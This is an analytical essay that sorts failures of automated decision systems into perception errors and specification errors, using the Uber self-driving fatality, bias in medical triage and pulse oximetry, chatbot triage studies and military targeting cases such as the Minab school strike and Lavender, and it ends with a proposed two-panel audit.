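The public record of Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 is far more detailed. On the night of 18 March, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software registered, and the last entry below comes from KPBS (2019).

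| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |
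| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's class to assign it a goal, such as "travel along this lane", and predicted its path from the goal and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. Herzberg kept walking towards the car's lane, but after each change the software treated her as a new object that wasn't moving.

A second fault was in the design, which gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a person's path from their speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB linked that failure to the missing crosswalk (quoted in Streetsblog SF, 2019) and wrote that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (also reported by Fortune, 2019).

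The third problem was in the rules for emergencies. When the software detected a need to brake hard, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers worried about false alarms. If maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the car only sounded a warning and slowed gradually. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she braked only after the impact, Streetsblog SF reported.

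A correct prediction of Herzberg's path would have been enough to prevent the crash, but better braking rules alone probably would not have prevented it. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. With a correct prediction at that point, it could have stopped by braking at about 1.8 m/s², roughly a quarter of the 7 m/s² it was allowed to use, and the emergency rules would never have applied. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 24 metres away, and stopping at 7 m/s² takes nearly 28 metres. Removing the one-second delay at that point could therefore have made the impact slower but could not have prevented it.

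The decisive error was a perception error by the definitions used for school buses. That label can mislead, because the sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the car hit her. The software got her path wrong because engineers had not provided for people who cross away from crosswalks and had made it ignore an object's history whenever it reclassified the object. If they had written "yield to pedestrians at crosswalks" as a driving rule, the same oversight would have been a specification error. Uber later changed both the software's perception and its driving rules, so that it used an object's history to predict paths and braked automatically to soften a collision it could not avoid.

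### What an incident report should record

Investigators could analyze the Tempe crash in detail because Uber gave them a timestamped record of the software's estimates. Recall reports seldom contain such a record. On all six Waymo recall forms described above, Waymo left the space for the cause blank or marked it "not reported", although the defect descriptions sometimes partly explain the cause.

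To attribute a failure to the classifier or the rule, a report would need to include:

- the true value of each relevant predicate and the evidence for it, such as footage from the bus's stop-arm camera;
- the software's estimates from moment to moment, with scores and thresholds, and, if a remote agent supplied an estimate, the question, the images the agent saw and the time of the answer;
- the rules that applied, their ranking, and the action they demanded on those estimates;
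- the action the car took, its software version, and recent changes to any part;
- the results of any replays in which engineers replaced one part at a time.

If Waymo's school-bus filing had included the third item, readers could have told whether the cars started moving because of a real city bus or a false estimate.

Regulators already ask for much of this. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to supply video of each possible violation, from at least 30 seconds before it to at least 30 seconds after, along with any video of remote assistance. The agency also asked for the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users to be shown alongside the footage, with a short explanation of each decision. It requested the criteria by which the software or a remote agent decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also requested any relevant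 simulations Waymo had run, but did not require replays with single parts replaced.

NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing the incidents before and after 17 November 2025 by the encounters in each period would show whether the remedy had reduced the rate. The public can't do this calculation because NHTSA's notice of the new query marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

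## Medical triage: thresholds and proxy labels

Recall reports rarely show what was really on the road, but hospital records often show how sick a patient turned out to be. That makes it easier to measure errors in triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. Triage applies rules such as "if a patient needs immediate care, see them first" and "if a patient's oxygen saturation is below 92%, call a doctor". (Oxygen saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.)

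No test can establish that a patient "needs immediate care" the way a blood test establishes oxygen saturation, because the need depends partly on what would happen if the patient waited. Developers who want a classifier for it have to train on a proxy they can count, then choose the threshold score at which the answer becomes yes. A bad choice of proxy or threshold can look like a perception error or a specification error, depending on how the rule describes the patient.

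### When cost stands in for need

The best-known example comes from selecting patients for extra care. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so many systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using risk scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

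At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients' blood pressure and diabetes were also worse. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

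The software did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. These can keep patients from getting care, which lowers their costs however ill they are.

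The researchers then trained three new models the same way, changing only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The table shows who scored in the top 3% on each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
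| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

One can describe the original failure as a specification error. On this reading, the predicate is "will cost a lot next year", and the software estimated it well, but the rule "enrol the patients who will cost the most" picked the wrong people. A substitution test supports this reading, because the racial gap would have remained even if the hospital had known every patient's future costs exactly. The choice of label was not careless, since the programmes exist partly to save money and cost was the industry's usual measure.

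One can also describe the failure as a perception error, because the software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs and it underestimated those needs in Black patients. The software resembles the classifier that learned to recognise stationary buses because annotators had marked them all as active. The repair also fits this reading, because it changed the training label but not the enrolment rule.

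This seems better classified as a perception error, given the software's stated goal. If a hospital's written policy had been to enrol its most expensive patients, the same software would have involved a specification error instead. In either case, testing how well the software predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, and adding more training data with the same label would not have fixed it.

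The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Patients who see doctors less often may therefore look healthier than they are. Human review did not solve the problem either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, barely more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

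### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose a classifier estimates each patient's chance of having an emergency, and its estimates are accurate on average. These invented figures cover 1,000 patients.

| Estimated chance of an emergency | Patients | Real emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 5% | 160 | 8 |
| Under 1% | 700 | 2 |

If the hospital fast-tracks every patient who scores at least 20%, it catches 40 emergencies, misses 10 and raises 100 false alarms. If it lowers the cut-off to 5%, it catches 48, misses two and raises 252 false alarms. The classifier and its scores are the same in both cases. The lower cut-off catches eight more emergencies but raises 152 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra emergency caught.

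Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *M* be the harm of missing an emergency and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Rushing a patient through does less expected harm than waiting when the patient's chance of an emergency, *q*, satisfies *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which is the same as:

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A cut-off of 20% is right if a missed emergency is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 5% is right if it is 19 times as bad. The table can't show which ratio is correct. In a crowded department, a false alarm also keeps another patient waiting, so *F* may differ between hospitals, and between a Tuesday morning and a Saturday night at the same hospital.

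The cut-off therefore belongs in the specification, where doctors and managers can argue about it, and not in a settings file that only the engineers read. The rule could be "rush through anyone whose chance of an emergency is at least 5%". The classifier's task is then to estimate that chance correctly, which testers can check over many patients. The hospital still misses two emergencies with this cut-off. Both would be perception errors if the predicate were "is having an emergency". Under the 5% rule, however, the estimates may have been correct, and whoever approved the rule accepted a few such misses in advance.

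### When the sensor misreads one group

A triage rule based on oxygen saturation can be sound even when the saturation reading is wrong. Pulse oximeters estimate saturation by shining light through a finger, and PSNet's *Racial bias in pulse oximetry measurement* notes that hospitals use these devices to triage patients. An arterial blood gas test is more accurate but requires a needle in an artery.

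In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared the two methods in hospital patients who were receiving extra oxygen. They analysed 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients at the University of Michigan, and another 37,308 pairs from a larger group of hospitals (HealthDay News, 2021). They looked for cases in which the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96% but the true saturation was below 88%. In Michigan, this happened in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from White patients. In the other hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6% (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020, for both sets of results).

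A rule to call a doctor when oxygen saturation falls below 92% would have failed all of these patients, although it would have worked with the true values. This is a perception error, and it happens before any software runs. A triage model that uses oximeter readings will inherit the error, and testers who use the same readings as ground truth won't find it. An average over all patients could also look acceptable if most of them were White.

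The percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, not the share of low-oxygen cases that the oximeter missed. All the patients were already on oxygen in hospital, so the figures could differ in a waiting room.

A hospital could compensate by raising its cut-off from 92% to, say, 95%, which would catch some of the hidden cases but also cause more false alarms, including among patients whose readings were accurate. A separate cut-off for Black patients would be crude, since most of their readings in this range did not hide such low oxygen. Better oximeters would fix the error at its source. The US Food and Drug Administration warned about the problem in February 2021, and in January 2025 it proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers test oximeters on more people with a wider range of skin tones.

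### How often nurses get it wrong

The alternative to triage software is human triage, which is often inaccurate. More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level I (most urgent) to level V. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that 32.2% of visits were given the wrong level, with 28.9% rated too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough.

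Because few patients are critically ill, the 3.3% can be low even if triage misses many of them. Of those who turned out to need a critical intervention, only 66% had received one of the two most urgent levels. Some patients who needed a ventilator for septic shock were initially assigned level III.

Sax and colleagues defined the correct level by what happened after triage. For example, a patient at level III counted as under-triaged if they later needed certain critical drugs or a ventilator, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two types of resource, such as blood tests or X-rays. This let them score millions of visits automatically, but later events are an imperfect guide to whether the nurse was right. A patient may get worse unexpectedly after triage. Doctors may also order more tests for a patient who arrives with an urgent label, which would make the label look correct.

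Other standards give very different results. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* judged the same index by whether patients went on to a critical care unit, and found an error rate of 66.8%, nearly all of it over-triage. Its 145 patients had chest pain or breathlessness, so the case mix explains part of the difference. But under this standard, a nurse who hurries a patient with chest pain to a doctor makes an error if tests later rule out a heart attack, even though most people would call that good triage.

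A third option is to ask doctors. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage level as a physician for 53.1% of about 1,500 children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1%, and Grok 3 for 47.0%. But if the physicians were too cautious, an equally cautious model would score well. The definition of harm can also affect the measured error rate. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and suggests that the lowest may reflect a stricter definition that counted only harmful cases.

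None of these error rates separates perception errors from specification errors. If a patient assigned to level III later needs a ventilator, the nurse may have missed a sign, or seen it and followed guidance that ranked it too low.

### Chatbots that give triage advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health-advice feature for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend offered reassurance. Three physicians set the correct answers on a four-step scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In cases that needed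 only monitoring at home, 65% of responses were too cautious.

The emergency figure comes from only four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each presented with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One explanation described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. If the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, the model identified the finding but assigned the wrong urgency. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the 128 responses underestimated the urgency.

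In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six leading models of the time. With the original prompt, which demands a letter from A to D, 17% of answers to the four emergency cases were not urgent enough. That share was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models answered those same messages with a single letter.

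In their free-text answers to the two cases without test results, the models typically advised that the patient be seen that day. For ketoacidosis, they added that the patient should go to the emergency department if a home test gave a bad result or wasn't possible. Two of the six models, acting as judges, had to reduce this advice to one letter, and they often chose the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". The models may also have given different advice in the two formats, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to scoring.

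A physician who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for the asthma patient. If a visit within 24 to 48 hours had counted as correct for asthma, ChatGPT Health would have been wrong in five of the 64 emergency responses, or 8%, instead of 52%. The disagreement suggests that the asthma case may be indeterminate, in which case counting the 24-to-48-hour answer as a plain error is misleading. But three physicians set the original standard and only one disputed it, so this doesn't show that 8% is the right figure.

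### Recognising danger and choosing the urgency

A few studies score the two steps separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory cases and collected 50 responses from each chatbot to high-risk cases.

| | Recognised every warning sign | Gave an acceptable urgency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 44 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
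| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Grok 4.1 | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

These totals give only a range for the number of each kind of error. ChatGPT-5.5 gave the wrong urgency eight times but missed a warning sign only six times, so in at least two responses, and possibly all eight, it recognised every sign and still chose the wrong urgency. Cross-tabulating the responses would give the exact numbers, and the researchers must already have the data to do this.

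*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap for older models. Given ten full medical scenarios, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of responses on average, but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because naming any one condition from a list is easier than picking the best of five actions.

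Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for signs that a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, recognizes hazards internally. Its answers flagged only 65 of 144 hazardous cases (a sensitivity of 45%), but a probe trained on its internal activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time (an AUROC of 98.2%). The researchers call the difference a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but subtracting the two figures is not meaningful because sensitivity and AUROC measure different things.

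The probe may also have picked up on who wrote each case, which is easier than recognising danger. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a physician had written the case would score about 83%. But at least some of the internal information was useful, because the researchers' best attempt to use it corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made four of the 65 correct answers wrong.

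Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, found a similar pattern in three small models. Probes on the models' activations could distinguish emergencies from other cases about equally well whether the model had to answer with a letter or in free text. The formats differed most clearly where the model selected its answer.

Newer models also show a gap between finding evidence and choosing actions in hospital care. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of real patients at successive points in their treatment. The median F1 score was 48% for picking out the relevant evidence and 12% for choosing the next actions. The models do seem to be weaker at deciding what to do, since three physicians who did some of the same tasks beat the models' average by 19 points on actions and by only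 10 on linking evidence to conclusions. Actions might also be harder to match to a reference answer, but that would lower the physicians' scores too.

All these tests give the model a written case, which real patients may not supply. Bean and colleagues also asked 1,298 people in Britain to work through the ten scenarios, some with one of the three chatbots and others with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse at this than people without one, and were no better at choosing what to do. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A model that gives good advice on an incomplete description can still send the patient to the wrong place. Replacing the user's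 messages with the full scenario is a substitution test for this error, and the models did much better with the full scenario.

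## Military targeting: concepts that are hard to verify afterwards

A hospital can usually find out later how ill a patient was, but after an airstrike there may be no record to check against. The concepts are also harder to apply. For example, a system permitted to attack only combatants has to recognise a person's legal status.

### Combatants and military objectives in law

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Its principle of distinction requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Four articles give the details.

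- Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and certain related groups. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.
- Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as they do so.
- Article 52 sets two conditions for a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a school, house or place of worship is not in military use.
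- Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be.

A camera can detect a rifle, but a herdsman with a rifle may be a civilian, and a soldier asleep in a T-shirt is a combatant. A building's status can change within a day, as when troops move into a school or leave it. "Purpose" means intended future use, which is hard to observe. Classifiers and analysts therefore have to infer the status of a person or building from evidence such as uniforms, phone records and old photographs.

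The Protocol presumes civilian status when there is doubt, but does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. The law also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander can therefore make a perception error without breaking the law, or break the law by failing to check a target that turns out to be military.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but the principle of distinction still binds them as customary law. The Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual in 2023 to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

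### The Tornado that the Patriot classed as a missile

The 2003 shoot-down of a British Tornado is unusual because the target's identity was never in doubt afterwards. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait fired on the jet as it returned to base, killing both crew. The Patriot had classed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters like the battery's own. Britain's Ministry of Defence summarised its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

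1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
2. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed.
3. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

The board found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also criticised the rules of engagement and the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the Patriot would have reclassified it.

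Suppose the rule was "fire at an anti-radiation missile that is heading for the battery". The predicate was false and the Patriot estimated it as true, so this was a perception error. A predicate should describe the world and not the software's own test, so the software's criteria should stay out of the rule, as with the Warsaw landing. Writing them in would make this a specification error. The program applied its criteria as written, but the people responsible for them had made them too broad. Calling this a perception error therefore doesn't imply that the radar or the program malfunctioned. A rule to wait a little longer would probably also have saved the crew, at some risk to the battery if the missile had been real.

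Broad criteria were especially dangerous because nearly everything in the air was friendly. A task force of the US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even if Patriots misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000, they would have made about four such mistakes during the campaign.

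### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials have put the death toll at 175 or more. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and estimates that 157 to 168 people died, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

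Public evidence clearly shows that the building was a school. Citing an Amnesty International analysis, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that it had once belonged to an adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy, but that a wall was built to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink. The school also had a website with dozens of photos of its pupils and a local business listing, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

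There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike, although the government has been slow to acknowledge it. Officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for hitting the school with a Tomahawk missile, which no other country in the war uses. President Trump had said a few days earlier that the strike "was done by Iran". Asked why no other official was blaming Iran, he said that he didn't "know enough about it" and would accept the inquiry's results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the matter was under investigation.

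The investigators submitted their findings in April to US Central Command (Centcom), which runs the war, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Centcom's commander said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings, the Associated Press reported. On 13 July, members of the US Senate (2026) wrote to Hegseth demanding the complete, unredacted investigation. Most of what follows therefore rests on anonymous officials and journalists' accounts of the inquiry.

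### An old label in a target database

Officers at Centcom created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target, according to The New York Times. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

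The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when the wall had already stood for at least two years. Newer imagery would have helped, but someone who looked carefully at the old imagery might also have questioned the label.

This was a perception error by the definitions used for school buses. The predicate "this building is a military objective" had the value 1 in the database, but its true value was 0. The "classifier" was a chain of analysts and databases, and its answer may have been right when somebody first entered it. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that the military would have taken the building off the target list if it had identified the building as a school.

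Stale data differs from a missed school-bus lamp because a correct estimate can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose every entry in a target list is correct on the first day, and each year one site in 200 turns civilian without anyone noticing. After ten years, about 4.9% of the entries are wrong. A military that struck 1,000 sites from the list would hit about 49 civilian ones, even though a test on the first day would have found no errors. The rate is invented, but old data is common. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

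The problem also predates AI. In 1999, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### Who checked the target, and what did the AI do?

People had several opportunities to catch the error. Centcom officers are responsible for checking the data they receive, and when it is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with new satellite imagery. Target vetting, an optional further process, checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. According to The Decoder, Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one.

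Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their view that this directly contributed to the strike. If they are right, the military knew its information was old. Whether ignoring the warnings was a second error in the terms used here depends on the procedure. If an alert required a new check, skipping it was an application error. If commanders were free to ignore the alert, the procedure itself was at fault, because it allowed a strike on a site whose record was known to be out of date.

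There were also fewer people to object, because Hegseth had cut the military's civilian-protection staff by about 90%. A US official told NPR (2026) that Centcom had one person left working on reducing civilian casualties. NPR cautions that nobody can attribute the strike directly to these cuts.

AI's role is the most disputed part of the story. The military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence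 officers. The two accounts may be compatible if the software mostly ranked sites already on a list. None of the accounts establishes what the software did with the school's entry.

Officials told The New York Times that human failure probably caused the error and that new technology was unlikely to have done so. Albergotti's sources agree, saying that the naval compound would have been on a list compiled over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have found the school. That seems plausible, but the warning would have had to reach the target database, and the analyst's 2019 note did not reach it.

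Others think the question of whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and quotes former officials who say that the systems largely worked as programmed while people may have been unable to keep up. Testing this would require rerunning the planning with the same list but fewer targets per day, to see whether anyone checked the school. The reported appeal to "expediency" is some evidence that haste mattered, but the bad entry had survived several reviews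 in peacetime.

The legal question doesn't depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike violated the laws of war and was not a "blameless mistake", because the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. That argument is strong because the school was easy to find online.

### Maven's earlier record

The Pentagon began using Project Maven's image-recognition software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. A strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi illustrates the difference between detecting an object and establishing its status. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he was being driven home from work at an olive press (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The attack killed his two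 friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people wrongly treated its occupants as a threat. With a less sensitive detector, the three men might not have been attacked. Improving the classifier for a visible predicate such as "vehicle" can therefore lead to more wrongful attacks if the inference from "vehicle" to "combatants" remains weak.

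Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia for Airwars and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. The Intercept published the same analysis under the stronger headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. A rise after December 2017 would not show that Maven caused it. In March 2017, President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes, and the number of strikes then grew. Either change could have increased civilian deaths even if Maven made no difference.

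A better test would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven, under the same rules of engagement. Outsiders can't do this because the number of Maven-aided strikes is still classified. The analysis does give reason to doubt confident claims that the software made targeting more precise, since their supporters lack the same figures or have not published them.

### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

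In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using data such as their communications. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

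The sources said that the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 had no such affiliation. The 20-second check would have missed nearly all of these mistakes, because it tested a target's sex and not whether he was affiliated with Hamas.

The 90% figure also depends on what "affiliated" means. Hamas governed Gaza, so it employed police officers and civil defence workers as well as fighters. One source said the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. These workers are normally civilians under the law. If 15 of every 90 people the checkers counted as correct were civilian employees, 90% of the sample would be affiliated with Hamas, but only 75% would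 be lawful targets on that basis.

If the rule was to attack combatants, training on civil defence workers taught the software the wrong concept, and each civilian it marked as a result was a perception error. If commanders had deliberately adopted a rule to attack anyone on Hamas's payroll, marking the same civilians would be a specification error, because the rule covered people whom the law protects. Officers also told Abraham that the required score and the definition of an operative changed over time, so no single accuracy figure could describe the system throughout the war.

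The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The two accounts conflict on what the software does and how analysts check targets, and outsiders do not have the scores or the sample needed to resolve the conflict.

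### Why error rates are seldom available

Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Testers can calculate these figures because people can label the objects in an image. The figures don't measure how often a correctly identified truck belonged to a civilian.

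Calculating an error rate for legal status requires establishing what each target was, but the strike may have destroyed the building, the documents and the witnesses. The Minab school left an unusually good record, with a website, years of satellite images and hundreds of relatives. Three men in a car at night leave much less evidence, and if Barakat had died too, his account of the journey would have been lost.

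Militaries also investigate only some strikes, usually after a public allegation, so these cases are not a representative sample. They have little reason to find out whether the people they decided not to attack were combatants, so false negatives go uncounted.

The military that defines the target category usually also judges whether a strike hit a valid target. An officer who counts every Hamas employee as an operative will record the death of a civil defence worker as a success. Outside investigators can apply the legal definition instead, but they rarely have access to the intelligence used to plan the strike.

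For fixed sites, a military could avoid some of these problems by checking before it attacks. It could draw entries at random from its target list, have analysts who haven't seen the old labels examine current images and public records, and count how many labels are wrong. The analysts would have evidence to check because the buildings would still be standing. This would not work as well for people, whose membership of an armed group may be secret, but it could have identified a school with a painted sports field.

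## Measuring the two error rates separately

A blind check of randomly chosen sites would show how many labels in a target list are wrong, but not how often the rules permit a wrongful attack on a correctly labelled site. To measure both, auditors need to judge separately what the facts of each case were and what the right action was given those facts.

### An audit with two panels

For the school-bus rule *R*, an audit could run as follows.

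1. The auditors list every occasion in a month on which one of the company's cars came near a stopped school bus. They need the bus operators' location records for this, because a car that failed to detect a bus won't have logged one.
2. They divide the list into strata, groups that they expect to have different error rates, and draw encounters at random from each. From each encounter they pick one moment at random.
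3. A fact panel watches the video, reads the bus's electrical log and records the true values *p*. Its members have a written designation of "signals are active" but don't see the software's estimates.
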